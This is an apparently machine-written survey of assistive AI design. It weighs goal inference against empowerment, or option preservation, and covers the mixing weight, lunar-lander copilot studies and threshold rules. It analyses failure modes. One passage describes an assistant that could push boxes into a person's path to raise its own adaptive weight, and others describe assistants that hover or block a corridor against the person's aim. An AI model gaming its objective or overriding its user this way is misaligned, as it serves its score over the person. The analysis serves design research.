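# Combining goal inference with preserving a person's options: how to set the weight between them

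## Two ways to help someone whose goal is unknown

An assistant, meaning an AI system or robot that helps a person with a task, often has to act before it knows what the task is. For example, a workshop robot may detect a hand moving towards a shelf and have to fetch a tool without knowing which one the person wants. Researchers have developed two general ways to help in this situation. In goal inference, the assistant uses what the person does or says to estimate what they want, then helps them get it. In choice maximisation, the assistant acts to keep as many outcomes as possible within the person's reach, without guessing which one they want.

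An assistant that infers a person's goal can guess wrong and help with the wrong thing. One that only protects options can obstruct someone who has made up their mind, because finishing almost anything closes off alternatives. Many designs therefore combine the two, which requires a way to set how much each counts. This can be a coefficient in a formula, a threshold, a confidence level or a prior probability. We call any of these the mixing weight.

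### Inferring the goal

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces goal inference to Kalman's 1964 idea in control theory that an observer can recover the objective behind optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell brought the idea into AI in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, under which that behaviour makes sense. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns a high total under a given reward function.

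The assistant usually infers the person's goal with Bayes' rule. The designer lists the candidate goals, gives each a prior probability, and specifies how likely the person would be to take each action if they had that goal. Whenever the person acts, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the likelihood of the action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

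Everything turns on the likelihood. If people always took the best action for their goal, one clumsy step would rule out the true goal for good, so designers assume instead that better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones. The literature calls this model noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality after the distribution it borrows from physics. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) applies it to a person walking to an unknown destination:

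P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for the goal) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions

The rationality parameter β sets how closely the person follows their own interest. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action. The same paper also interprets β as how much confidence to place in the model of the person.

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors and wants to reach the room behind one of them. A step towards that room's door has value 1 and any other step has value 0. The assistant initially gives each room a probability of 0.25. After one step towards the kitchen door, the probability of the kitchen is 0.48 if the designer has set β to 1, 0.71 if β is 2, and 0.87 if β is 3. A second step in the same direction at β = 1 also brings it to 0.71. The probability depends only on β multiplied by the number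 of steps, so the designer's choice of β affects the assistant's certainty as much as the person's movement does.

The value of β often comes from data on people whose goals were known. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) studies shared autonomy, in which a person and an assistant control one machine together. It calibrates its goal model on 1,968 cursor movements with labelled targets and arrives at β = 10, with a uniform prior over the goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers tune a language model on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs, the noisy-rational formula reduces to a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard practice there is to hold β constant, and proposes varying it with the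 expected reliability of each judgement.

In the 2022 work on rationality levels, overestimating β did particular damage to the inferred reward, and estimating β along with the reward avoided much of that damage. Suppose the person in the hall is only pacing. An assistant that assumes β = 3 will assign a probability of 0.87 to one room after a single step, although the step carries no information and the probability should still be 0.25.

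Two extensions make the method more general than the hall example suggests. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, treats many kinds of feedback as noisy choices from an explicit or implied set of options, so that one formula can handle all of them. For whole trajectories, *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) gives the posterior as the prior multiplied by the exponential of the total reward, divided by a normalising term for each goal that reflects what trajectories in general would earn under it. Because of this term, a trajectory supports a goal only so far as it earns more than an average trajectory would. Otherwise, a goal that nearly any trajectory satisfies would always be judged the most likely.

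### What behaviour cannot settle

Noisy rationality is an assumption that no amount of observation can establish. Mindermann and Armstrong formalised this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018). They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward it receives.

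The person who walks to the kitchen may want to be there and plan well, may want nothing and walk there by fixed habit, or may want above all to avoid the kitchen and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. All three explanations predict the same steps. More data will not show which is right, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer already has complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, and the problem remains. Drawing on an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that an agent acting on such an inference cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

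Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, is not enough to identify a person's values from their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour has to contain roughly the information in that behaviour, and the absurd pairs contain little else, so their programs are close to the minimum length. Flipping the sign of both planner and reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, and the paper has to stipulate what counts as reasonable.

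They also claim that the sensible account of a person is *more* complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture with qualitative support. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shift what they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the sizes of such effects.

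The noisy-rational formula is a simple example of the same gap. It contains β and the reward only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. Observations therefore can't rule out the reading in which the person tends to act against their own goals. Only the designer's requirement that β be positive does so. Mindermann and Armstrong call such requirements normative assumptions.

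People infer each other's goals fairly well, and Mindermann and Armstrong attribute this to priors about rationality that people share and did not learn from observation. A designer can give an assistant the same priors. Estimating β also helps, since the 2022 work found that a noisy-rational model with a learned β approximates many known biases, but it does not help with every error. Someone who misremembers where the kitchen is and walks briskly to the wrong door looks exactly like a highly rational person who wants the other room. This is misspecification, a modelling error that more evidence cannot correct within the model. A posterior of 0.95 holds only if the model of the person is right, which is the main reason for wanting a second method.

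### Keeping options open

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, without having any particular bottle in mind, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, turns this sort of preparedness into a number. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow:

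empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later states)

Mutual information, the I in the formula, measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The formula takes the maximum because empowerment measures what the agent *could* do, regardless of what it actually does. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Four reachable rooms give 2 bits, eight give 3, and one gives 0.

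Counting the rooms a person can reach is not enough in general, because outcomes can depend on chance. If the person has four levers and each opens one of the four doors at random, all four rooms are still possible. But the choice of lever doesn't affect which door opens, so empowerment is zero.

Salge and colleagues mostly studied agents that pursue their own empowerment. An assistant can instead pursue someone else's, and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest case for building one that does only that. It argues that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more health, wealth, knowledge and influence, so a safe AI could empower people and leave the rest to them, without needing a detailed model of human values that might be wrong. The essay acknowledges problems with the measure. If empowerment counts what a person can perceive, a mirror raises their score because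 it shows their every movement. Raw channel capacity also counts outcomes people could never work out how to reach, such as typing the exact characters that would give them a fortune in cryptocurrency.

Two related measures recur in this literature. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) defines another agent's "choice" as the number or entropy of states it reaches under its own policy, whereas empowerment takes the best case over all policies. A helper can therefore estimate choice from observation, without a simulator. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER as the average value an optimal agent could obtain over a distribution of reward functions, excluding the reward of the state it already occupies. POWER therefore depends on which goals the designer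 puts into the distribution, while empowerment is defined without reference to goals.

A small experiment gives some support for helping in this way. In a simulated game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave a fleeing agent three helpers and rewarded them for how much choice the agent had, with a small penalty for crossing the edge of the playing area. Pursuers caught the agent 2.87 times per episode on average, against 7.55 times with no helpers. Helpers that received the fleeing agent's own reward did much worse, with 6.94 captures per episode, probably because captures are rare, while the reward for choice gives helpers something to learn from at every step.

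The same paper shows the standard failure. An agent wants an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, where it would have few places to go. With a short planning horizon and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance to preserve the agent's options. A longer horizon fixed this, and the experimenters could tell because they knew where the apple was. An assistant that does not know the goal cannot make that check. Salge and colleagues had already warned that maximising empowerment will not direct an agent towards a desired state where empowerment is low.

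A subtler fault is that empowerment counts a person's influence in bits whether or not that influence is relevant to any goal they might have. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can reject an interface that lets the person attain every candidate goal in favour of one that gives them wide influence over things irrelevant to all of those goals. In the hall, three working light switches have eight combined settings and yield 3 bits, while four open doors yield only 2.

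### The weight between them

Combining the two methods might cover the faults of each. Sam Brown wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had planned to research ways of combining choice maximisation with goal inference, perhaps with some active learning, in which curiosity or uncertainty leads the assistant to seek information. He gave up the plan because he could not see how to do it without a tuning parameter that would be either "hackable" or arbitrarily "locked-in". The forum's *Value lock-in* page, which indexes posts about values becoming impossible to change, lists his post with the date 16 November 2022.

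Both halves of the dilemma need more exact definitions than the post gives. A weight is *fixed in advance* if the designer sets it before use and evidence does not change it. Brown objected that such weights hard-code a guess about how far to trust the inferred goal, and that guess may be wrong. A weight is *manipulable* if the assistant can change it through its own actions to score better.

Brown presented this worry as his own rather than a research community's, and he did not prove that the two cases are the only possibilities. He also suggested that weighting by a continually updated confidence in the inferred goal might be an improvement. Intermediate options seem possible, such as a weight that responds to evidence the assistant cannot influence, or one that the person sets.

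In the constructed example of the four rooms, boxes clutter the hall, and the assistant can do one of two things. It can keep all four doors usable, which leaves the person 2 bits of choice but is slow, so reaching the right room is worth only 0.6 to them. Or it can clear the way to one room by piling the boxes against the other three doors. This leaves the person 0 bits of choice and is worth 1 to them if the assistant guessed the right room and 0 if it didn't.

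Let p be the probability the assistant gives to its best guess, and let w be the mixing weight, the bonus it receives for each bit of choice it preserves. Keeping the doors usable scores 0.6 + 2w. Clearing one path scores p. So the assistant commits to its guess only if

p > 0.6 + 2w

The table adds the number of steps the person must take towards one door before the assistant commits, under the noisy-rational model from earlier.

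| Weight per bit (w) | Assistant commits if p is above | Steps at β = 1 | Steps at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | never | never |

When w is 0.2 or higher, the assistant never commits, because doing so would require a probability above 1. Even if the person has a hand on the kitchen door, the assistant goes on keeping the other three options open. Similarly, a copilot that gives too much weight to preserving options keeps a lander hovering while its pilot tries to land. The choice of β also matters. Doubling it makes the assistant commit sooner at most settings of w, so this parameter in the model of the person acts as part of the mixing weight, which designers may overlook.

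If p is accurate and the four rooms are all the person cares about, w = 0 (the first row) is the best setting, because the 0.6 already includes everything the open doors are worth to them. At w = 0.1 and p = 0.75, the assistant passes up an expected 0.75 for a certain 0.6. A positive weight guards against errors in p. In the earlier case of the person who was only pacing about, an assistant that wrongly assumes β = 3 reaches p = 0.87 after one step. At w = 0.1 it still commits, and the person gets 0.25 on average instead of 0.6. At w = 0.15 it would have waited, at least until the next step. The right weight depends on how often the model of the person is wrong and by how much, which can't be determined from the model itself.

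A designer might therefore prefer a weight that adapts. Suppose w rises each time the person changes direction, because an undecided person needs options. The assistant can then raise w by pushing a box into the person's path to make them turn. If enough turns raise w from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for keeping the doors usable doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, but the person still gets 0.6.

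## A lunar-lander copilot with a fixed weight

The assistant that pushes boxes into people's way can raise its score only because the weight responds to something it can influence. A designer can rule this out by fixing the weight before use. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", built a copilot for a video game on this plan and tried it on twenty players. Their assistant learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

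reward = original reward + c × the person's empowerment

The original reward covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of what the person wants, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient c, which is zero or larger, is the mixing weight.

Du and colleagues use a drawing of a robot that operates four doors to show what the second term rewards. One door is too small for the person to fit through, and two of the others lead to the same place. The robot gains by opening a door to each of the two places the person can reach. Opening the other two doors adds nothing, because they don't let the person get anywhere new.

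### Goal inference against empowerment

Du and colleagues first compared the two methods separately in a simulated grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal cell, but blocks too heavy for them to move are in the way. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move a block to an adjacent free cell. In one scenario the person starts in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other they start at the centre with a block on each side. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

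The goal-inference assistant's candidate goals were either two cells including the true goal, two cells excluding it, or every cell on the grid. The empowerment assistant sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. The table gives the success rate, with the mean number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
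|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference works better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. In that case, empowerment took about 20% more steps from the corner and 87% more from the centre. With a long or wrong list, goal inference failed in up to half the trials, while empowerment never failed. The step counts leave out these failures, so they make goal inference look better than it was in those conditions. The 2.27 in the third row covers only the half of the trials in which the person arrived.

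In every failure, the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and moved a block onto it. The person walked up to the block and waited beside it because no other move would bring them closer. The assistant learns only from the person's actions, so it got no more evidence and left the block there until time ran out.

An assistant with a more careful model of the person might have avoided this failure. If every cell is a candidate, someone whose goal was under a block would be likely to stand still beside it, so the assistant could treat the waiting as evidence. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where *AvE* (2020) appeared, asked in a published report exactly how this baseline updates its probabilities. Some of the 50% failure rate may therefore be due to this version of goal inference rather than the method in general. If the true goal is missing from the candidates,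 though, the assistant can't infer it from the person's behaviour, even with a better model of the person.

The empowerment assistant avoids the trap because a block next to the person reduces the number of places they can go. Du and colleagues point out that a stuck goal-inference assistant could free the person by switching to empowerment, and they take this as a reason to combine the methods. However, their grid favours empowerment. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that in both of the paper's test environments, having more reachable states directly improves the person's chance of reaching the goal.

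### The copilot

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. People find it very hard. The copilot shares the controls with the player and earns a reward for landing at the right site. It can see the player's last 20 inputs but not where the site is. It leaves the player's input alone unless another action looks better by a set margin, a rule Du and colleagues took from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

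Calculating empowerment at every step would have been too slow for a copilot that learns while someone plays, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. From each state, the program simulates 10 random sequences of actions and takes the variance of the lander's final positions. If the final positions vary widely, the program treats the pilot as having a lot of control in that state. For a swinging pendulum, whose true empowerment is known, the substitute correctly peaks when the pendulum is upright. In the grid, it succeeded in 99% of corner trials and all centre trials, but it was slower than true empowerment, taking 8.79 steps in corner trials and 6.71 in centre trials.

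High variance in outcomes doesn't show that the person controls them. The four levers that open doors at random would give the person no empowerment, but they would still score well on the substitute because the outcomes vary. Du and colleagues state that the substitute assumes noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. A NeurIPS reviewer imagined a wheelchair using it to choose between a pedestrian crossing and going out into traffic. Traffic would score higher because it can lead to many different outcomes, while the crossing almost always leads to the other side of the road.

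Du and colleagues used simulated pilots to choose the coefficient. They tried values from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 performed best. The next table gives the percentage of successful landings over 100 episodes for each pilot with its best copilot, averaged over 10 random seeds. Without a copilot, a simulated pilot that had learned to play well and could see the landing site landed successfully 58.2% of the time.

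| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot, no empowerment term | Copilot, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways only | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The empowerment term helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes. That pilot did worse with an ordinary copilot than alone, perhaps because the copilot treated the mistakes as evidence of the pilot's goal. The term made almost no difference to the laggy pilot.

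Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played 50 episodes with each copilot, after 25 episodes of practice. Nobody told them how the copilots differed, and the order varied between players. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the empowerment term and 33% of the time with it, with standard deviations of 9 and 7 points. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). On their project page, Du and colleagues attribute the difference to stability. They report that the copilot with the term slowed the craft down, while the other sometimes took over the controls and crashed.

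The players' own reports are weaker evidence. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the term and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The only rating that was still significantly higher was for whether the copilot made parts of the task easier. Players' comments suggest that they gained stability but lost some control over moving left and right. The method was meant to increase people's control, and it roughly doubled their success rate, but there is no clear evidence that they felt more in control.

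### Hovering

Du and colleagues reported in *AvE* that when c is too high, the copilot overrides the player and hovers, which prevents the landing. Brown's forum post links this behaviour to *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but that is the earlier work the lander experiment builds on, not the source of the finding.

A NeurIPS reviewer had worked out why this should happen. Close to the ground, more of the simulated trajectories end at the same spot, so the variance falls. The goal of the game is to land, but landing removes almost all of the lander's options.

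A hypothetical example shows how large c must be for hovering to score higher than landing. Suppose a landing is worth 100 points more than running out of time, the variance is 1 unit higher in the air than on the ground, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Ignoring discounting, a copilot that hovers throughout collects an extra 1,000 × c, because it receives the bonus at every step, while the landing reward comes only once. Hovering therefore scores higher if c is above 0.1, or above 0.05 if the designer allows 2,000 steps. Doubling the episode length has the same effect as doubling the weight c, even though the length is not in the formula.

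The units matter in the same way. Variance is in squared units of distance, so recording positions in centimetres instead of metres makes the bonus 10,000 times larger. The published value of 0.001 suits this game, this way of recording positions and this time limit. Du and colleagues could find it by trial because they knew where the flags were and could count the landings. A designer who does not know what people want cannot count successes in this way.

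### What the coefficient was weighing

The lander is a looser example of combining the two methods than it first appears. The copilot adds a rough measure of the player's options to the game's built-in reward for landing. That reward was not inferred from anyone's behaviour through IRL, and the copilot does not assign probabilities to candidate landing sites.

One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the copilot still combines goal inference with empowerment. It earns points for landing at a site it can't see, and it has a record of the pilot's inputs, so it can learn to infer the site from them. Du and colleagues agree that some implicit inference happens. The landing reward is also necessary, because empowerment alone would leave the craft in the air. But the coefficient still balances empowerment against a true reward. If the copilot misreads the pilot during training, the craft lands in the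 wrong place and the copilot loses points. An assistant that relies on an inferred reward gets no such correction, because it measures success only by that reward.

Du and colleagues left combining explicit goal inference with empowerment to future work. I know of no later system that adds a person's empowerment to a reward recovered by IRL, though one may exist. Much of the later work moved further from goal inference. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the variance with a learned estimate of how much the person's actions influence what happens next, and tests it on harder versions of the same grid and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to language models that complete people's text and code, again without inferring a goal. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) comes closer to combining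 the two, since its copilot steps in when its own action has a higher expected value than the pilot's. But it estimates that value without reference to any particular goal, and it doesn't compare the options each action leaves the pilot.

In 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reviewed this line of work and described it as keeping the human side free of goals. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), nearly all of it concerns one assistant and one person, or treats anyone else as an opponent. A coefficient on one person's empowerment gives no value to a bystander's empowerment.

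### The missing scale

Suppose a designer built the missing hybrid by replacing the landing reward with one inferred from the pilot using IRL. The coefficient would then weight a quantity in bits against one that has no units.

Behaviour shows which outcomes a person prefers, but it doesn't determine the scale of the rewards that represent those preferences. If someone always takes the best action, multiplying all their rewards by 10 doesn't change their choices. Assuming noisy rationality doesn't determine the scale either, because the model's predictions depend only on β times the reward. A β of 1 with a reward of 1 fits the same steps as a β of 0.1 with a reward of 10. The designer therefore chooses the scale by convention, often by setting β to 1.

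The posterior is the same under either convention, but the assistant's behaviour is not. In the four-room example, keeping the doors usable scored 0.6 + 2w and clearing one path scored p. With rewards ten times larger, these become 6 + 2w and 10p, and the assistant commits to its best guess if

p > 0.6 + 0.2w

At w = 0.2, the assistant used to need a probability above 1, so it never committed. Now it needs only 0.64, which it reaches after two steps, either at the original β of 1 or at a β of 0.1 with step values ten times as large. The person, the rooms and the evidence have not changed. The designer would have to raise w to 2 to restore the old behaviour.

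*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) studies the formal objective closest to this sum. Its agent maximises a known reward plus the agent's *own* empowerment, with a separate factor on each. Dividing all the values in the formula for the best policy by the empowerment factor leaves only the ratio of the two factors, which multiplies the reward. Doubling both factors therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling its factor. If a robot's designers write its reward, they can tune the ratio like any other setting, but if the reward is known only up to a multiple, the ratio is also known only up to a multiple.

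The obvious repair is to rescale every inferred reward so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. The weight w is then the share of that range the assistant will give up to preserve one bit of choice. But rescaling treats every goal as equally important. Someone looking for a screwdriver and someone looking for the fire exit both have a best outcome worth 1, so the assistant will trade either goal against preserving options at the same rate. To treat the two differently, the assistant needs to know how much each goal matters, and it may not be able to infer that from a person's route through a building.

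Empowerment has a scale problem too, even though bits are a well-defined unit. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' case of the two interfaces, the useful one lets the person attain any of four goals and gives 3.70 bits of empowerment over three steps, while the useless one offers only seven irrelevant switches and gives 9 bits.

If attaining the goal is worth 1 and the assistant adds w for each bit, it picks the useful interface only when w is below about 0.19. If the calculation looks six steps ahead instead of three, the same paper's formulas give 18 bits for the useless interface and 4.64 for the useful one, so w has to be below about 0.07. An assistant with w = 0.1 would therefore pick the useful interface when looking three steps ahead but the useless one when looking six steps ahead, so a designer who fixes w also has to fix the horizon.

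### When people want fewer options

The hovering copilot also illustrates a problem that better units would not solve, which is that people often *want* to give up options. A tourist boards a submarine and can't get off for hours, a protester asks to be tied to a tree, and someone who buys a house has less money and fewer places to live. Brown worried that an assistant devoted only to choice would keep people in whichever situation left them the most options and never let them give any up to get what they want.

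One reply is that hovering keeps the most options open only over a short horizon. A real lander has limited fuel, and a pilot who crashes has no options left, so landing safely preserves the most options over a long enough horizon. A longer horizon likewise stopped Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper from blocking the corridor to the apple. Lengthening the horizon works when a commitment eventually creates enough new options to make up for those it closes. It doesn't help a person who wants to spend money on a good meal, which creates no new options, and a very long horizon would lead the assistant to hoard their savings.

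The more general reply is that the weight needn't be large. An assistant that adds w per bit will let a person commit whenever the gain in reward is more than w times the bits they give up. With w = 0.1, someone in the hall can trade 2 bits for any improvement above 0.2. If the assistant has read the goal correctly, they lose at most 0.2 in reward when it refuses such a trade. The lander experiment supports this reply, because at c = 0.001 the copilot made the craft steadier and still let people land it.

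But a small weight gives little protection when the assistant has the goal wrong. In the example where the person was only pacing and the assistant gave one room a probability of 0.87, it will wait only if w is at least 0.135. Suppose that on another day the hall has fewer boxes, so keeping all four doors usable is worth 0.9 to the person instead of 0.6. They tell the assistant plainly that they want the kitchen and don't mind losing the other doors. Clearing the path is worth 1, but the assistant will do it only if w is below 0.05, so no single value of w leads it to act correctly on both days.

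## Thresholds in place of weights: shared control and code completion

A weight sets how much progress toward the inferred goal the assistant should give up for each bit of choice it preserves, and the designer has to set it before knowing what effect it will have. Alternatively, the designer can set a threshold for how well a plan must serve the inferred goal. Among the plans that meet it, the assistant picks the one that leaves the person the most options. Choosing this threshold may be easier than deciding how much a bit of choice should count.

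### A floor in the four-room hall

Suppose the assistant in the four-room example gives the kitchen a probability of 0.7 and each other room 0.1. Suppose it also has a third plan, to pile the boxes against two of the doors and keep the kitchen door and one other usable. This is quicker than keeping all four usable, so it is worth 0.8 to the person if the door to their room stays usable and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that it stays usable is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the plan's expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

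| Plan | Expected value | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the way to the kitchen | 0.7 | 0 |
| Keep two doors usable | 0.64 | 1 |
| Keep four doors usable | 0.6 | 2 |

With a weight of w per bit, clearing one path scores 0.7, keeping two doors scores 0.64 + w, and keeping four scores 0.6 + 2w. Keeping two doors beats clearing one path only if w is above 0.06, and it beats keeping four only if w is below 0.04, so the assistant doesn't choose it at any weight. Instead, the assistant switches from clearing one path to keeping four doors as w passes 0.05. With a floor of 0.62 on expected value, the assistant does keep two doors, because keeping four falls below the floor and keeping two leaves more choice than clearing one path.

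A floor and a weight are still closely related. The standard way to maximise one quantity while keeping another above a floor is to add a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which charges for any shortfall:

bits + λ × (value − floor)

Once λ is fixed, the floor only adds a constant, so the assistant ranks plans by bits + λ × value. Dividing by λ gives value + (1/λ) × bits, which is the weighted sum again with w = 1/λ. In many problems, each floor therefore has a matching weight that an algorithm can search for. In the hall, the search for a floor of 0.62 ends at λ = 20, or w = 0.05. At that weight, one door and four doors tie at 0.7 and two doors score 0.69, so the search finds the correct λ but still misses the two-door plan.

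If the floor only has to hold on average over many days, the assistant can do better than two doors by clearing one path on one day in five and keeping four doors on the rest, which gives an average value of 0.62 and an average of 1.6 bits. At a weight of 0.05, the two plans score equally, so that weight doesn't produce this mixture either. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of the same difficulty, where no linear combination of rewards leads to the desired policy. They keep updating the multiplier while the agent acts, and let the agent's choices depend on the multiplier's current value. In the hall, the weight on each bit would drop after a run of poor days and rise after good ones, and the assistant would alternate between plans. That may suit someone fetching tools all week, but someone looking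 for the fire exit needs the floor to hold every time.

In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani have an agent maximise its own empowerment, which is the information its next few actions carry about the resulting state. The agent may choose those actions in any way that keeps their average value at or above a floor. Because it can mix action sequences in any proportion, empowerment trades off smoothly against value, and every attainable floor has a matching multiplier. Fixing a floor still differs from fixing a multiplier across states, since one multiplier for the whole environment would imply a different floor in each state. Catenacci Volpi and Polani set the floor state by state. They expect the lost reward to be worthwhile mainly when goals change often and unexpectedly.

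A fixed floor also has faults, which appear when p, the probability of the kitchen, changes. The next table shows how many doors the assistant keeps usable under three rules, assuming the other rooms share the remaining probability equally.

| p | Weight of 0.04 per bit | Floor of 0.62 | Within 10% of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | four | no plan qualifies | four |
| 0.65 | four | one | four |
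| 0.70 | one | two | two |
| 0.87 | one | two | one |
| 1.00 | one | two | one |

With a fixed floor, the assistant narrows the person's options more at p = 0.65 than at p = 0.70, because at 0.65 clearing one path is the only plan that meets the floor. At p = 1 the assistant still keeps a second door usable, which leaves the person 0.2 worse off, because it has no reason to improve on a plan that meets the floor. A margin measured from the best plan avoids both problems, since at least one plan always qualifies and the assistant narrows the person's options as it becomes more certain.

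### A copilot with a margin

The lander copilot's rule for overriding the pilot, which comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, uses this kind of margin. The copilot learns to estimate the value of each of six actions, which combine steering left, right or not at all with the main engine on or off. It measures each value from that of the worst action, and an action qualifies if

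value above the worst ≥ (1 − α) × the best action's value above the worst

The copilot then takes the qualifying action that matches the pilot's input on the most controls. If the pilot steers left with the engine off and that doesn't qualify, the copilot may steer left with the engine on.

The copilot protects the pilot's choice by staying close to what the pilot asked for, rather than by counting the pilot's options as empowerment does. It stays close partly because people steer by watching what their own actions do, and a copilot that keeps ignoring their input deprives them of that feedback.

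The margin α runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only the best action qualifies, so the copilot flies the craft and uses the pilot's input only as evidence about where to land. At 1, every action qualifies and the pilot flies alone. Multiplying all the values by 10 or adding 1,000 to each doesn't change which actions qualify. Reddy and colleagues chose the formula for this reason, and it removes the problem of the missing scale, at least for this decision.

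However, the margin depends on how bad the worst action is, so the rule is most lenient when mistakes do the most damage. Suppose the best action is worth 100, the pilot's is worth 60 and the worst is worth 20. The pilot's action is halfway up the range, so it qualifies if α is at least 0.5. Now suppose the worst action leads to a crash and is worth −900. The pilot's action is still 40 points below the best, but it qualifies at any α above 0.04. With α at 0.5, an action could be 500 points below the best and still qualify. High above the ground, where all six actions might be within a point of each other, the copilot would override the pilot over a difference of 0.6 points. The game runs at 50 frames per second and one action seldom decides a landing, so gaps as wide as 1,000 points may be rare.

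Reddy and colleagues tried different values of the margin α on simulated pilots. An α of 0 worked best for a pilot that only steered sideways, and about 0.5 worked best for the laggy pilot and the one that made random mistakes. In their main comparison, a copilot at α = 0.8 raised the laggy pilot's success rate from 15% to 29% and cut its crash rate from 75% to 19%. A copilot flying alone landed successfully in only 3% of episodes because it couldn't see the landing site. When the team gave the copilot the candidate sites and information about how pilots behave, Bayesian goal inference made it more helpful to the laggy pilot.

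Twelve people then played 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot, after 20 practice episodes. The team chose an α of 0.6 heuristically, to suit the game's difficulty and the average player's skill, and strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard. Every player landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot, and both differences were significant (p < 0.0001). Players with a copilot also landed successfully more often than the copilot did alone, although they crashed more often than it did. The players found the copilot useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too focused on steadying the craft at the expense of landing it.

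The copilot applied an α of 0.6 only while the player was pressing a key. Otherwise α dropped to 0 and the copilot took over. A separate key let players ask for no thrust without handing over control. In a study with a real quadrotor, the team set α to 1 when the person pressed a key and 0 when they didn't. Four people had to land the quadrotor on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object, such as a red chair. They turned the camera first and then let the copilot fly to the pad. They succeeded significantly more often with the copilot than without it, though the team calls the evidence mainly anecdotal because of the small sample. No designer had to choose a compromise value, because the person switched between the two extremes. This works when the task divides into a part the person cares about and a part they are happy to hand over.

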